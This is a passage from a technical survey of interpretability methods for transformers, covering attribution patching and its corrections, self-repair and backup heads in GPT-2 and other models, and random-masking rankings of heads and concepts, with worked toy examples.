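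EAP-IG still misses a backup head that stays inactive on both the clean and corrupted prompts. The head's output doesn't change between them, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is. An integration path that partly switches off the primary head would give the backup head some credit, because the backup head would start to activate along the path.

Hanna and colleagues tested their method, EAP-IG, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They replaced every connection outside a circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on every task. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On the prompts about Mary and John, circuits from both methods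 levelled off at about 60% of the intact model's performance, while circuits based on exact activation patching quickly passed 80%.

Across all connections, EAP-IG's rank correlation with exact patching was significantly lower than EAP's, although EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching on roughly the top 50. Some disagreement is expected, because exact patching changes one connection at a time and would score A as 0. Testing the circuits can't show which ranking handles redundancy better either, because a circuit that contains B but not A still performs perfectly. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't establish whether their circuits were complete.

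They also tried a path that interpolates the activations of one sublayer at a time, so that the heads in a layer move together. It produced circuits of similar quality. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the compute this path requires grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. A simpler method, which averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, did as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. In the four-head model, this average is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, the same as the full integral.

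### Adding the second derivative

*When Attribution Patching Lies* keeps the aim of estimating each component's separate effect and tries to make the estimate more accurate. If a patch changes a component's activation from a to a + δ, the Taylor expansion of the metric M is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder.

The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the entries of a. Attribution patching uses only the first-order term, and the correction adds the second-order term. Differentiating the gradient's dot product with δ gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ without computing all of H. Taking the dot product of Hδ with δ then gives the second-order term. The calculation takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

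For the saturated head, the correction changes the estimate from −0.0009 to −0.010, which is still about a hundredth of the true change. To handle such cases, a multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts and recalculates both derivatives at the start of each part. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate for the saturated head is −0.86.

The paper also defines a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

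R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|).

Screen-Flag-Fix runs attribution patching on every component, flags those whose R exceeds a threshold, and corrects only those. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

On GPT-2, correcting only flagged components reportedly achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. It is unclear how flagging saves this much for the one-step correction, because computing R already requires the second-order term. Flagging makes more sense when the next step takes more computation, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

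### Where the error comes from

The paper argues that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component rather than from the component itself. For MLP neurons, it compares the second derivative of the metric with that of the neuron's own activation function. In three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Using the activation function's second derivative as a correction produced errors above 750%.

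This comparison is weaker than it looks because the local correction, as written, omits the derivative of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, which the chain rule requires. The paper's other results also suggest that most of the error arises at the neuron itself. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches made before the activation function and 4.3% for patches made after it. If most of the error arose further downstream, moving the patch shouldn't have reduced it so much. The argument for downstream error is more convincing for heads, since a change to a head's output doesn't first pass through an activation function in the head.

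### How much the correction improves the estimates

The experiments covered five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2 with 9 billion. The one-step correction reduced the typical relative error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons patched before the activation function.

The gains were less consistent for the five components with the largest true effects. The table gives their average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here vary one head at a time.

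| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

In Pythia-410M, the patch was too large for a single step, which more than doubled the error. The large errors that remain on some tasks are puzzling, because integrated gradients along a single head's path should converge on the exact effect. But on the Pythia task, the error was 18.5% with 35 steps, slightly higher than with 10. Too few steps can't easily explain this, so the setup may have another source of error.

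A better estimate can still make an individual head's rank more accurate. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. Across all 144 heads, however, the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.568 before the correction to 0.567 after it.

GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. But GIM is designed to raise the scores of redundant components, and this test counts any difference from the single-patch effect as an error.

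For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper estimates that integrated gradients on separate heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. Exact patching is also feasible at this scale because it needs one forward pass for each of the model's 1,024 heads. The paper used it as the reference. A fast estimate is more useful for neurons because there are far more of them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a small sample exactly and uses the median error to adjust the remaining estimates. It recommends using the results alongside tests of how components work together.

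### The missing cross terms

The four-head model is linear in each gate, so the second derivative with respect to a is 0, and so is the correction. The paper treats R as infinite when the first-order estimate is 0, so Screen-Flag-Fix would flag A, B and D, correct each by 0 and leave them tied.

The mixed derivative ∂²v/∂a∂b, which is −10, captures the redundancy. *When Attribution Patching Lies* acknowledges that patching several components together requires such cross terms, but omits them because they don't affect the result of patching one component alone. The number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them all would grow as the square of the number of components.

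An appendix describes a faster calculation that seems to conflict with this definition. It computes one Hessian-vector product for all the components and gives each component its part of the result. In the four-head model, each head's score would then include half of the cross term, so A and B would each score 5. Those scores would reveal the redundancy, but they would no longer estimate the effect of patching each head alone.

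The cross terms miss the redundancy if a third head can do the same job, and so does removing heads in pairs. Integrated gradients would give each of the three heads a score of 10/3 if all the gates opened together.

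## What compensates when a head is removed?

In the four-head model, B can do A's job by assumption. In trained transformers, researchers have traced compensation to later attention heads, MLP neurons and the final layer normalisation. Attention can also shift between tokens within one head, as described earlier. The source of the compensation matters for a ranking. If a spare head takes over, removing the first head alone understates its importance. If a later unit was already cancelling part of the first head's output, the small effect of removing that head may accurately measure its net contribution.

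### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case is the circuit behind the prompts about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 over all prompts.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out most of the task:

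1. Several heads detect that one of the names has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) use this information to steer later heads' attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching, in which they replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which they call negative name movers, had the opposite effect and lowered the right name's logit.

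Removing the name movers caused eight other heads, the backup name movers, to begin copying the correct name to the output. Gong and colleagues later measured how much the backups help on their own prompts. The intact model had an average logit difference of 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

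To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other parts of the model probably compensated for the freezing. Normalisation wasn't the main reason for the backups' response, since they kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects when the normalisation divisors were fixed.

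### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and named it the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the model's most likely next token, relative to the average logit.

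For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removal deletes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except near the output. In one example, removing the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute more.

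McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all the later layers' direct effects. In the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

Later attention layers contributed much more to the compensation when the removed layer was early, but when it was layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs. In the intact model, those MLPs lowered the most likely token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Once the attention layer stopped raising that logit, the MLPs lowered it less. The 70% therefore includes both layers that raised the logit more and layers that lowered it less.

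The study covers one model and one kind of prompt. It also removes whole layers, so it can't show which heads respond or whether removing a single head would trigger the same response.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and used general text instead of a special task. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

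self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Almost nothing compensated for the loss on some tokens, while on others the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the change in the logit when the head was removed. A constant correction therefore could not recover a head's direct effect from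 its removal score.

Part of the repair came from layer normalisation. Pythia models run attention and the MLP side by side in each layer, so no head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Only the normalisation divisor can respond when such a head disappears. If the divisor is S before the removal and S′ after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

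If the removed head's output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, the normalization divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other part of the model has taken over its function.

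The replacement value affects how often this happens. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda inserted values from other text, on 99% when they used the average, and on all of them when they used zero. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation. Across many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide, partly because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to stop extreme values from dominating.

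MLP neurons supplied another part of the compensation. Like the erasing layers in Chinchilla, these neurons often lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the head's removal. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens, so averaging over prompts would hide much of each neuron's role. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and partly cancelled one another out.

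### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain why some heads make the right answer less likely. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, because simple copying is often wrong. On the prompts about Mary and John, copying a name is right, so the same behaviour lowers the correct name's logit.

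The head's weights support this explanation. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities for web text.

Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. When the name movers raise the logit of "John", head 10.7 detects the prediction and lowers that logit. When the name movers are removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks and the logit difference partly recovers.

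McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total change. Other heads had no large negative effect at first but began to support the right name after the removal. McDougall and colleagues found that these backup heads compensate through a different mechanism from the negative name movers.

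The studies attribute different shares to each part of the model:

| Study | Removed parts | Layer normalisation | Later heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Whole layers of Chinchilla | No separate figure | Larger share when the removed layer is early | Almost all of the response at layer 23 |
| Rushing and Nanda | Single heads in several models | About 30% of the head's direct effect | No overall figure | No overall figure, but a few neurons often matter greatly |
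| McDougall and colleagues | Three name movers in GPT-2 small | Outside the calculation | 39% from two negative heads, the rest from other heads | Outside the calculation |

These shares can't be combined into a single breakdown because the 39% is a share of the compensation by heads alone, whereas the 30% is a share of the removed head's direct effect.

### A counterweight that is always active

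Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend the idea behind copy suppression to self-repair in general. They argue that later units already oppose an important unit's signal in the intact model. When the signal is removed, this opposition stops, which looks like a response to damage.

Complete removal shows only the two extremes, so they varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. They measured the difference between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the effect.

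They set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and Δ is the partner's activation minus its own. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0 the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later unit. They gave that unit its value from the partner statement, with the core altered there by the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Their affine law states that

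E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0 and γ is a fixed gain. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, the unit is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own is −0.404 and γ is −0.399 on true statements. The neuron therefore contributes about −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 when the core carries no information, and almost 0 when the core has its partner's value. Neutralising the core raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, but the neuron still counts against the right answer.

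Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of each unit's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. But the test doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might have done well. Joining the nearest measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did, and a quadratic curve did better still. The results support a smooth, nearly linear response, but not an exactly linear one. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the lines no longer fit.

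Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. One likely reason is that deleting a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while moving the core towards its partner's value doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on the name circuit in GPT-2 small. They took the activations of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on a prompt with the two names swapped, mixed varying amounts of them into the same heads on the original prompt, and measured the responses of the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and the paper lists five of these as backups. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight when head 10.7 was also changed in the same way as the name movers.

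Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next head. It accounts for about two-thirds of the ten slopes combined, while McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads together. The two studies altered different sets of name movers and measured the response differently, so the figures needn't agree. Which heads follow the law also depends on the measurements at a dose of 1. Without them, two of the ten heads no longer pass the test, and a head in an earlier layer, which the name movers can't influence, passes.

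The dose account may explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Replacing an activation with a value v is equivalent to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ,

which differs from one pair of prompts to the next. Replacing head 9.6 with its average gave 40% of the pairs a dose outside the range from −1 to 1. For head 9.9 the figure was 8%. An experiment that applies "the same" ablation to every prompt may therefore be applying many different doses. Whether this accounts for the variation in Rushing and Nanda's results remains untested, since they used ordinary text without matched pairs.

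### Telling a backup from a counterweight

Suppose head A adds 10 points directly, but removing it lowers the total by only 3. The difference could equally come from a backup that adds 7 points when A is absent or a counterweight that subtracts 7 points while A is present.

| Measurement | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact performance | 10 | 3 |
| Change when A is missing | −3 | −3 |
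| Change when the other unit is missing | 0 | +7 |
| Change when both are missing | −10 | −3 |

In both cases, A's direct effect is 10, its total effect is 3, and the interaction between the two units is 7, but the correct ranking differs. The total effect is too low a measure of what A does when the other unit is a backup, but it correctly measures A's net contribution to performance when the other unit is a counterweight. In that case, the direct effect is too high.

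Removing the other unit alone can separate these cases. Performance should rise if that unit is a counterweight and stay the same if it is a silent backup. The unit's contribution in the intact model also helps to tell them apart. The eight backups in GPT-2 small had a combined direct contribution of 0.57 to the right answer even before the name movers were removed, so as a group they were neither silent nor working against the answer. Some could still be counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' sense, which depends on the slope, because a head that helps a little in the intact model and more when the name movers weaken also has a negative slope.

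Partly weakening the name movers provides a further test. If the gain is fixed, weakening them by 10% should release about 10% of the compensation, whereas a backup that switches on only after a serious failure would not respond until the weakening reached some threshold. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grew as they removed one, two and then three name movers, which suggests a gradual response.

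A straight line doesn't rule out a dormant backup, though. In Gong and colleagues' constructed example, described earlier, the backup contributes nothing in the intact model, but its contribution rises in a straight line as the primary units weaken. The disagreement is therefore about units that respond only to a large loss, not a small one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a unit would contradict their account, and say they haven't ruled it out. Their smallest change to the core was a dose of ½, so smaller changes would make a sharper test. Freezing the compensating unit wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that performance would fall.

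Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis may explain why a transformer has such units. It proposes that many layers each act to reduce the remaining error in the current prediction. If one head fails to copy a name, the information that a name is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can act on it. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups copied the name. They also found heads whose direct effect shrank when the head's own output was added to its input. The reduction was proportional to the amount added, so a fixed gain could also explain it. The hypothesis may not cover every head, since induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, did not seem to benefit from self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

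### Ranking by direct effect

If compensation distorts removal scores, a researcher can rank heads by direct effect instead. To calculate a head's direct effect, the researcher divides its output in the intact model by the normalisation divisor, then takes the dot product with the correct token's unembedding vector. For a logit difference, the dot product uses the correct token's vector minus the incorrect token's. One forward pass gives every head's score. Compensation by later units doesn't change these scores because those units' outputs stay fixed.

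On the prompts about Mary and John, this kind of measurement ranks the three name movers highest, although removing them barely lowers the logit difference. It doesn't show which heads could replace them, and a backup head that contributes nothing while they are intact scores 0. It also doesn't subtract what other heads cancel, so the name movers' scores include the part of their output that head 10.7 cancels.

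A larger gap is that direct effect misses what heads do through other heads. The S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend by changing their queries, and the model would have trouble choosing the right name without this information. Wang and colleagues had to repeat path patching with those queries as the target to find the S-inhibition heads. Direct effect also misses heads that work at earlier tokens. McGrath and colleagues point out that only units at the last token can write directly to the prediction, so these heads score 0 by definition. In Chinchilla, the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

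*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. It traces each neuron's effect through the later attention heads to the model's output, and so finds important neurons that a direct-effect ranking would miss. To measure how much these indirect effects matter, it ablates them and tests the model on ImageNet.

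In a 12-layer version of CLIP, the neurons with significant second-order effects were in fairly late MLP layers. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of the images, so a ranking averaged over the whole dataset could place such a neuron near the bottom, just as averaging over classes hides some units in convolutional networks. A given neuron's effects also lay roughly along one direction, which makes it easier to describe what the neuron adds when it matters. Second-order effects cover only routes through one set of attention heads, so an early neuron may score low because its influence passes through several layers of heads and MLPs.

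Distance from the output also causes trouble for the Influence Score, which Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) designed for a classifier that detects prompt injection, text meant to manipulate a language model. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 12 layers. For each head, the score is

Δ × C × α.

Here Δ is the dot product of the head's output with the direction that separates "injection" from "benign" in the final layer, C is the head's share of its attention layer's output, and α is the layer's weight relative to the other layers. The shares depend on how close each contribution is to the total it helps form. The score needs no gradients or ablation.

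The highest scores were mostly in the last two layers. To test the ranking, Bouger and colleagues removed the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks. F1, a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, fell by 0.014 from about 0.912. It fell by 0.009 when they chose the heads by Δ alone and by 0.007 when they chose them by contribution alone. But for heads important on correctly classified benign prompts, Δ alone produced the largest drop, 0.015 against 0.009 for the full score, so the extra factors didn't consistently improve the ranking.

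Bouger and colleagues suspect that redundancy kept the drops small. That is plausible, but the heads may instead have mattered little. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't compare the chosen heads with random ones or check whether other heads changed after the removal.

They say the method's main limitation is that it uses the final layer's direction to score every head. Intermediate layers represent information differently from the last one, so an early head's output may have a dot product near zero with the final direction even if later layers turn that output into evidence of an attack. They suggest learning a separate translation for each layer, as the tuned lens does. This could score early heads more fairly, but it would measure how well a head's output predicts the decision, and the output can predict the decision accurately even if later layers never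 use it.

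## Does removing many units at random give a better ranking?

Suppose a researcher removes head A thousands of times, each time along with a different random set of other heads. In the four-head model, some of these runs also lack B, and in those runs removing A lowers performance by 10 points, so A's average effect is above zero. Unlike a ranking by direct effect, this method lets the rest of the model compensate, but it removes so many units that the substitutes are sometimes missing too.

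### From hidden pixels to masked concepts

The idea comes from image classification. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of an image many times and record a classifier's confidence in a class each time. A pixel's score is the average confidence over the runs in which it stays visible:

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1].

Here I is the image, M is a random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, f is the confidence and λ is the pixel. The method needs no gradients or access to the model's internals. In one example, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photo of sheep, and the scores showed that the mistake came from the one black sheep.

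Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a coarse grid, keeping each cell with a fixed probability, enlarging the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. They don't mask each pixel independently because scattered changes to single pixels can alter the classifier's answer by themselves, and the number of possible masks would be enormous.

Kowal and colleagues applied the same idea to the inside of video transformers. They first group the features in each head into connected regions of space and time, then cluster similar regions from different videos into concepts. Each concept covers certain tokens in each video, and masking the concept sets the features at those tokens to zero. Their scoring method, Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS), works as follows:

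1. Draw a random set of concepts from all layers and heads.
2. Mask all of them in the same run and measure how much performance falls.
3. Repeat this K times with new random sets.
4. For each concept, add up the losses from the runs that masked it and divide by K.

As a formula, the score of concept i is

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (P₀ − Pₖ) × 1[run k masks i],

where P₀ is the intact model's performance, Pₖ is the performance in run k, and the last factor is 1 if the run masks concept i and 0 if it doesn't. Kowal and colleagues used 4,000 runs for most models and 8,000 for one whose scores took longer to settle.

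They justify masking many concepts by saying that transformers, unlike convolutional networks, tolerate small changes in their attention layers. They cite two studies that removed heads from language-processing models, but those studies didn't test video models or concepts. Many convolutional networks also tolerate single removals, so the case for CRIS depends mainly on its own tests.

### What the average measures

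RISE averages performance over the runs that keep a unit, as *Explaining by Removing* points out, while CRIS averages the loss over the runs that remove it. Neither method subtracts the average over the other runs. A useless unit therefore gets a positive CRIS score, because other units are also removed in the same runs, which hurts performance.

This doesn't affect the ranking if every unit is missing equally often. Let p be the masking rate, Rᵢ the mean loss over runs that remove unit i, and Tᵢ the mean loss over runs that retain it. The mean loss over all runs is

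L = pRᵢ + (1 − p)Tᵢ.

Writing dᵢ for the difference Rᵢ − Tᵢ and rearranging gives

Rᵢ = L + (1 − p)dᵢ.

Since L and p are the same for every unit, ranking by Rᵢ gives the same order as ranking by dᵢ. RISE also gives this order, because its score equals the mean performance over all runs plus p × dᵢ.

For the four-head model with independent masking, the results at two masking rates are:

| Head | Mean loss when removed, p = 0.25 | Difference dᵢ, p = 0.25 | Mean loss when removed, p = 0.5 | Difference dᵢ, p = 0.5 |
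|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 4.6 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| D | 1.6 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

CRIS divides by the total number of runs instead of the number that removed the unit, so its score is p × Rᵢ only if each unit is missing in exactly its share of runs. With 4,000 runs and a masking rate of 50%, the number of times a concept is missing has a standard deviation of about 32, or 1.6% of the expected 2,000. If the mean loss is 30 points, a deviation of this size has the same effect on a concept's score as a change of about half a point in Rᵢ, which could reorder concepts with small effects. Dividing by the number of runs that removed the unit avoids the problem.

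Regression can also estimate the difference dᵢ. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), which removes random subsets of a model's components by setting their parameters to zero. For each example, it fits a linear equation that predicts the output from the list of missing components. If the removals are independent, each coefficient approaches dᵢ (or −dᵢ if the equation predicts performance instead of loss) as the number of runs grows. Regression can need fewer runs than simple averages because it accounts for some of the damage that other missing units cause.

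### The masking rate decides the order

In the four-head model, A's difference is 10p, since B is missing in a share p of the runs, and C's is 4 at any rate. C ranks above A when p is below 0.4, and A ranks above C when p is above 0.4. If m heads can all do the same 10-point job, all the others must be missing before the loss appears, and each head scores

10p^(m−1).

When the masking rate is near 0, this approach becomes single removal, and A scores about 0. When the rate is near 1, it tests restoring one head to an empty model, and A scores about 10. Raising the rate therefore shifts the score from measuring whether A is necessary to measuring whether it is sufficient. Averaging A's score over all rates from 0 to 1 gives 5, which is its Shapley value. In this model, A's score at masking rate p is 10p, which is also the derivative for A when every gate is open to 1 − p, so each masking rate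 corresponds to one point on the path of integrated gradients. Random removal and integrated gradients can give different results in a real model, because random removal never leaves a gate partly open.

A higher removal rate p isn't better for every arrangement of heads. If two heads form an AND gate worth 10 points, removing one makes a difference only when the other is present, so each scores 10(1 − p). At a rate of 50%, each head scores 5 whether the pair forms an AND gate or an OR gate.

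Published methods use very different rates. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, remove 25% of a video transformer's heads in each run. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, settled on rates of 1%, 2% or 5%, depending on the model and task. Kowal and colleagues describe their rate only as "a high percentage". Giving every possible subset the same chance would mean a rate of 50%. The table shows what one of several interchangeable heads would score at each rate, compared with 4 for C:

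| Masking rate | One of 2 heads | One of 3 heads | One of 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bair and colleagues, lowest) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 5% (Bair and colleagues, highest) | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 25% (Yang and colleagues) | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 50% (every subset equally likely) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

When 25% of heads are removed at random, a pair of interchangeable heads must do a job worth four times as much as C's for either head to tie with C. When 5% are removed, the job must be worth 20 times as much.

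Partial redundancy is easier to detect. In the earlier example modelled on documented backup heads, where B can recover only 7 of A's 10 points, A scores 3 + 7p, which exceeds C's score of 4 when p is above about 14%. At Yang and colleagues' rate of 25%, A would score 4.75 and rank above C, but at the rates of Bair and colleagues it wouldn't. A rate of 25% may therefore be high enough for many pairs, though not for larger groups of heads that can replace one another.

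### Tests on TCOW and VideoMAE

Kowal and colleagues tested CRIS mainly on two models. TCOW tracks an object through a video even when something hides it, and they scored it by how well the object's predicted outline overlapped with the true one. VideoMAE recognises actions, and they measured its accuracy on ten randomly chosen classes, one class at a time.

They compared rankings by the area under the deletion curve, which should be small when the most important concepts go first and large when the least important do. One comparison kept the concepts the same, using concepts built from random crops of the videos, and changed only the scoring method:

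| Scoring method | TCOW, most important first | TCOW, least important first | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one concept at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |

CRIS did better in all four tests, by a little on TCOW and by a lot on VideoMAE. In a second comparison, Kowal and colleagues used their own concepts, and CRIS clearly beat both occlusion and a random order. Integrated gradients did about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE. The researchers don't explain this difference. Redundancy alone may not account for it, since integrated gradients can also give redundant units credit when all of them change together.

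CRIS may outperform occlusion for at least two reasons. It includes some runs in which a concept's substitutes are missing. Its scores may also be more precise, because it makes large changes and averages each concept's score over many runs, while occlusion makes one small change for each concept. Repeating CRIS with the same number of runs but a much lower masking rate would help to separate these explanations. Cumulative removal also suits CRIS, because both involve models with many concepts missing.

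VideoMAE's accuracy rose when they removed up to 70% of its concepts, starting with the least important. Kowal and colleagues then used CRIS to prune whole heads for six action classes in which something spills, overflows or falls out of a container. They ranked the heads on training videos and tested the pruned models on validation videos:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Computation per video, in billions of operations |
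|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

They attribute the gain to removing concepts that are irrelevant to the chosen classes. The removed heads may also have supported competing classes. Without them, the model could predict spills more often, which would raise accuracy on videos of spills and lower it on the rest of the dataset's 174 classes. The pruning experiment also did not compare CRIS with random pruning or another ranking, so the evidence that many heads are unnecessary for these six classes is stronger than the evidence that CRIS is the best way to find them.

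### Three thousand runs on four models

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads of four larger video transformers, V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, each with 384 heads (24 layers of 16). In each of 3,000 runs, they removed 96 heads at random, replacing each head's output with its average over training videos and token positions. They then trained a new linear classifier on the model's final features and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of the intact model. A head's score is Rᵢ, the mean drop in accuracy over the runs that removed it. Because Rᵢ is a mean, a head doesn't score higher just because it was removed more often.

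At this rate, each head is missing from about 750 runs, and any two heads are missing together from about 187. That gives the experiment many chances to detect a redundant pair, although it credits each head in the pair with only a quarter of the value of the function they share. Retraining the classifier also changes which heads count as redundant, because a head gets a low score if the information it supplied is still in the features in some form, even one the original classifier could not have used.

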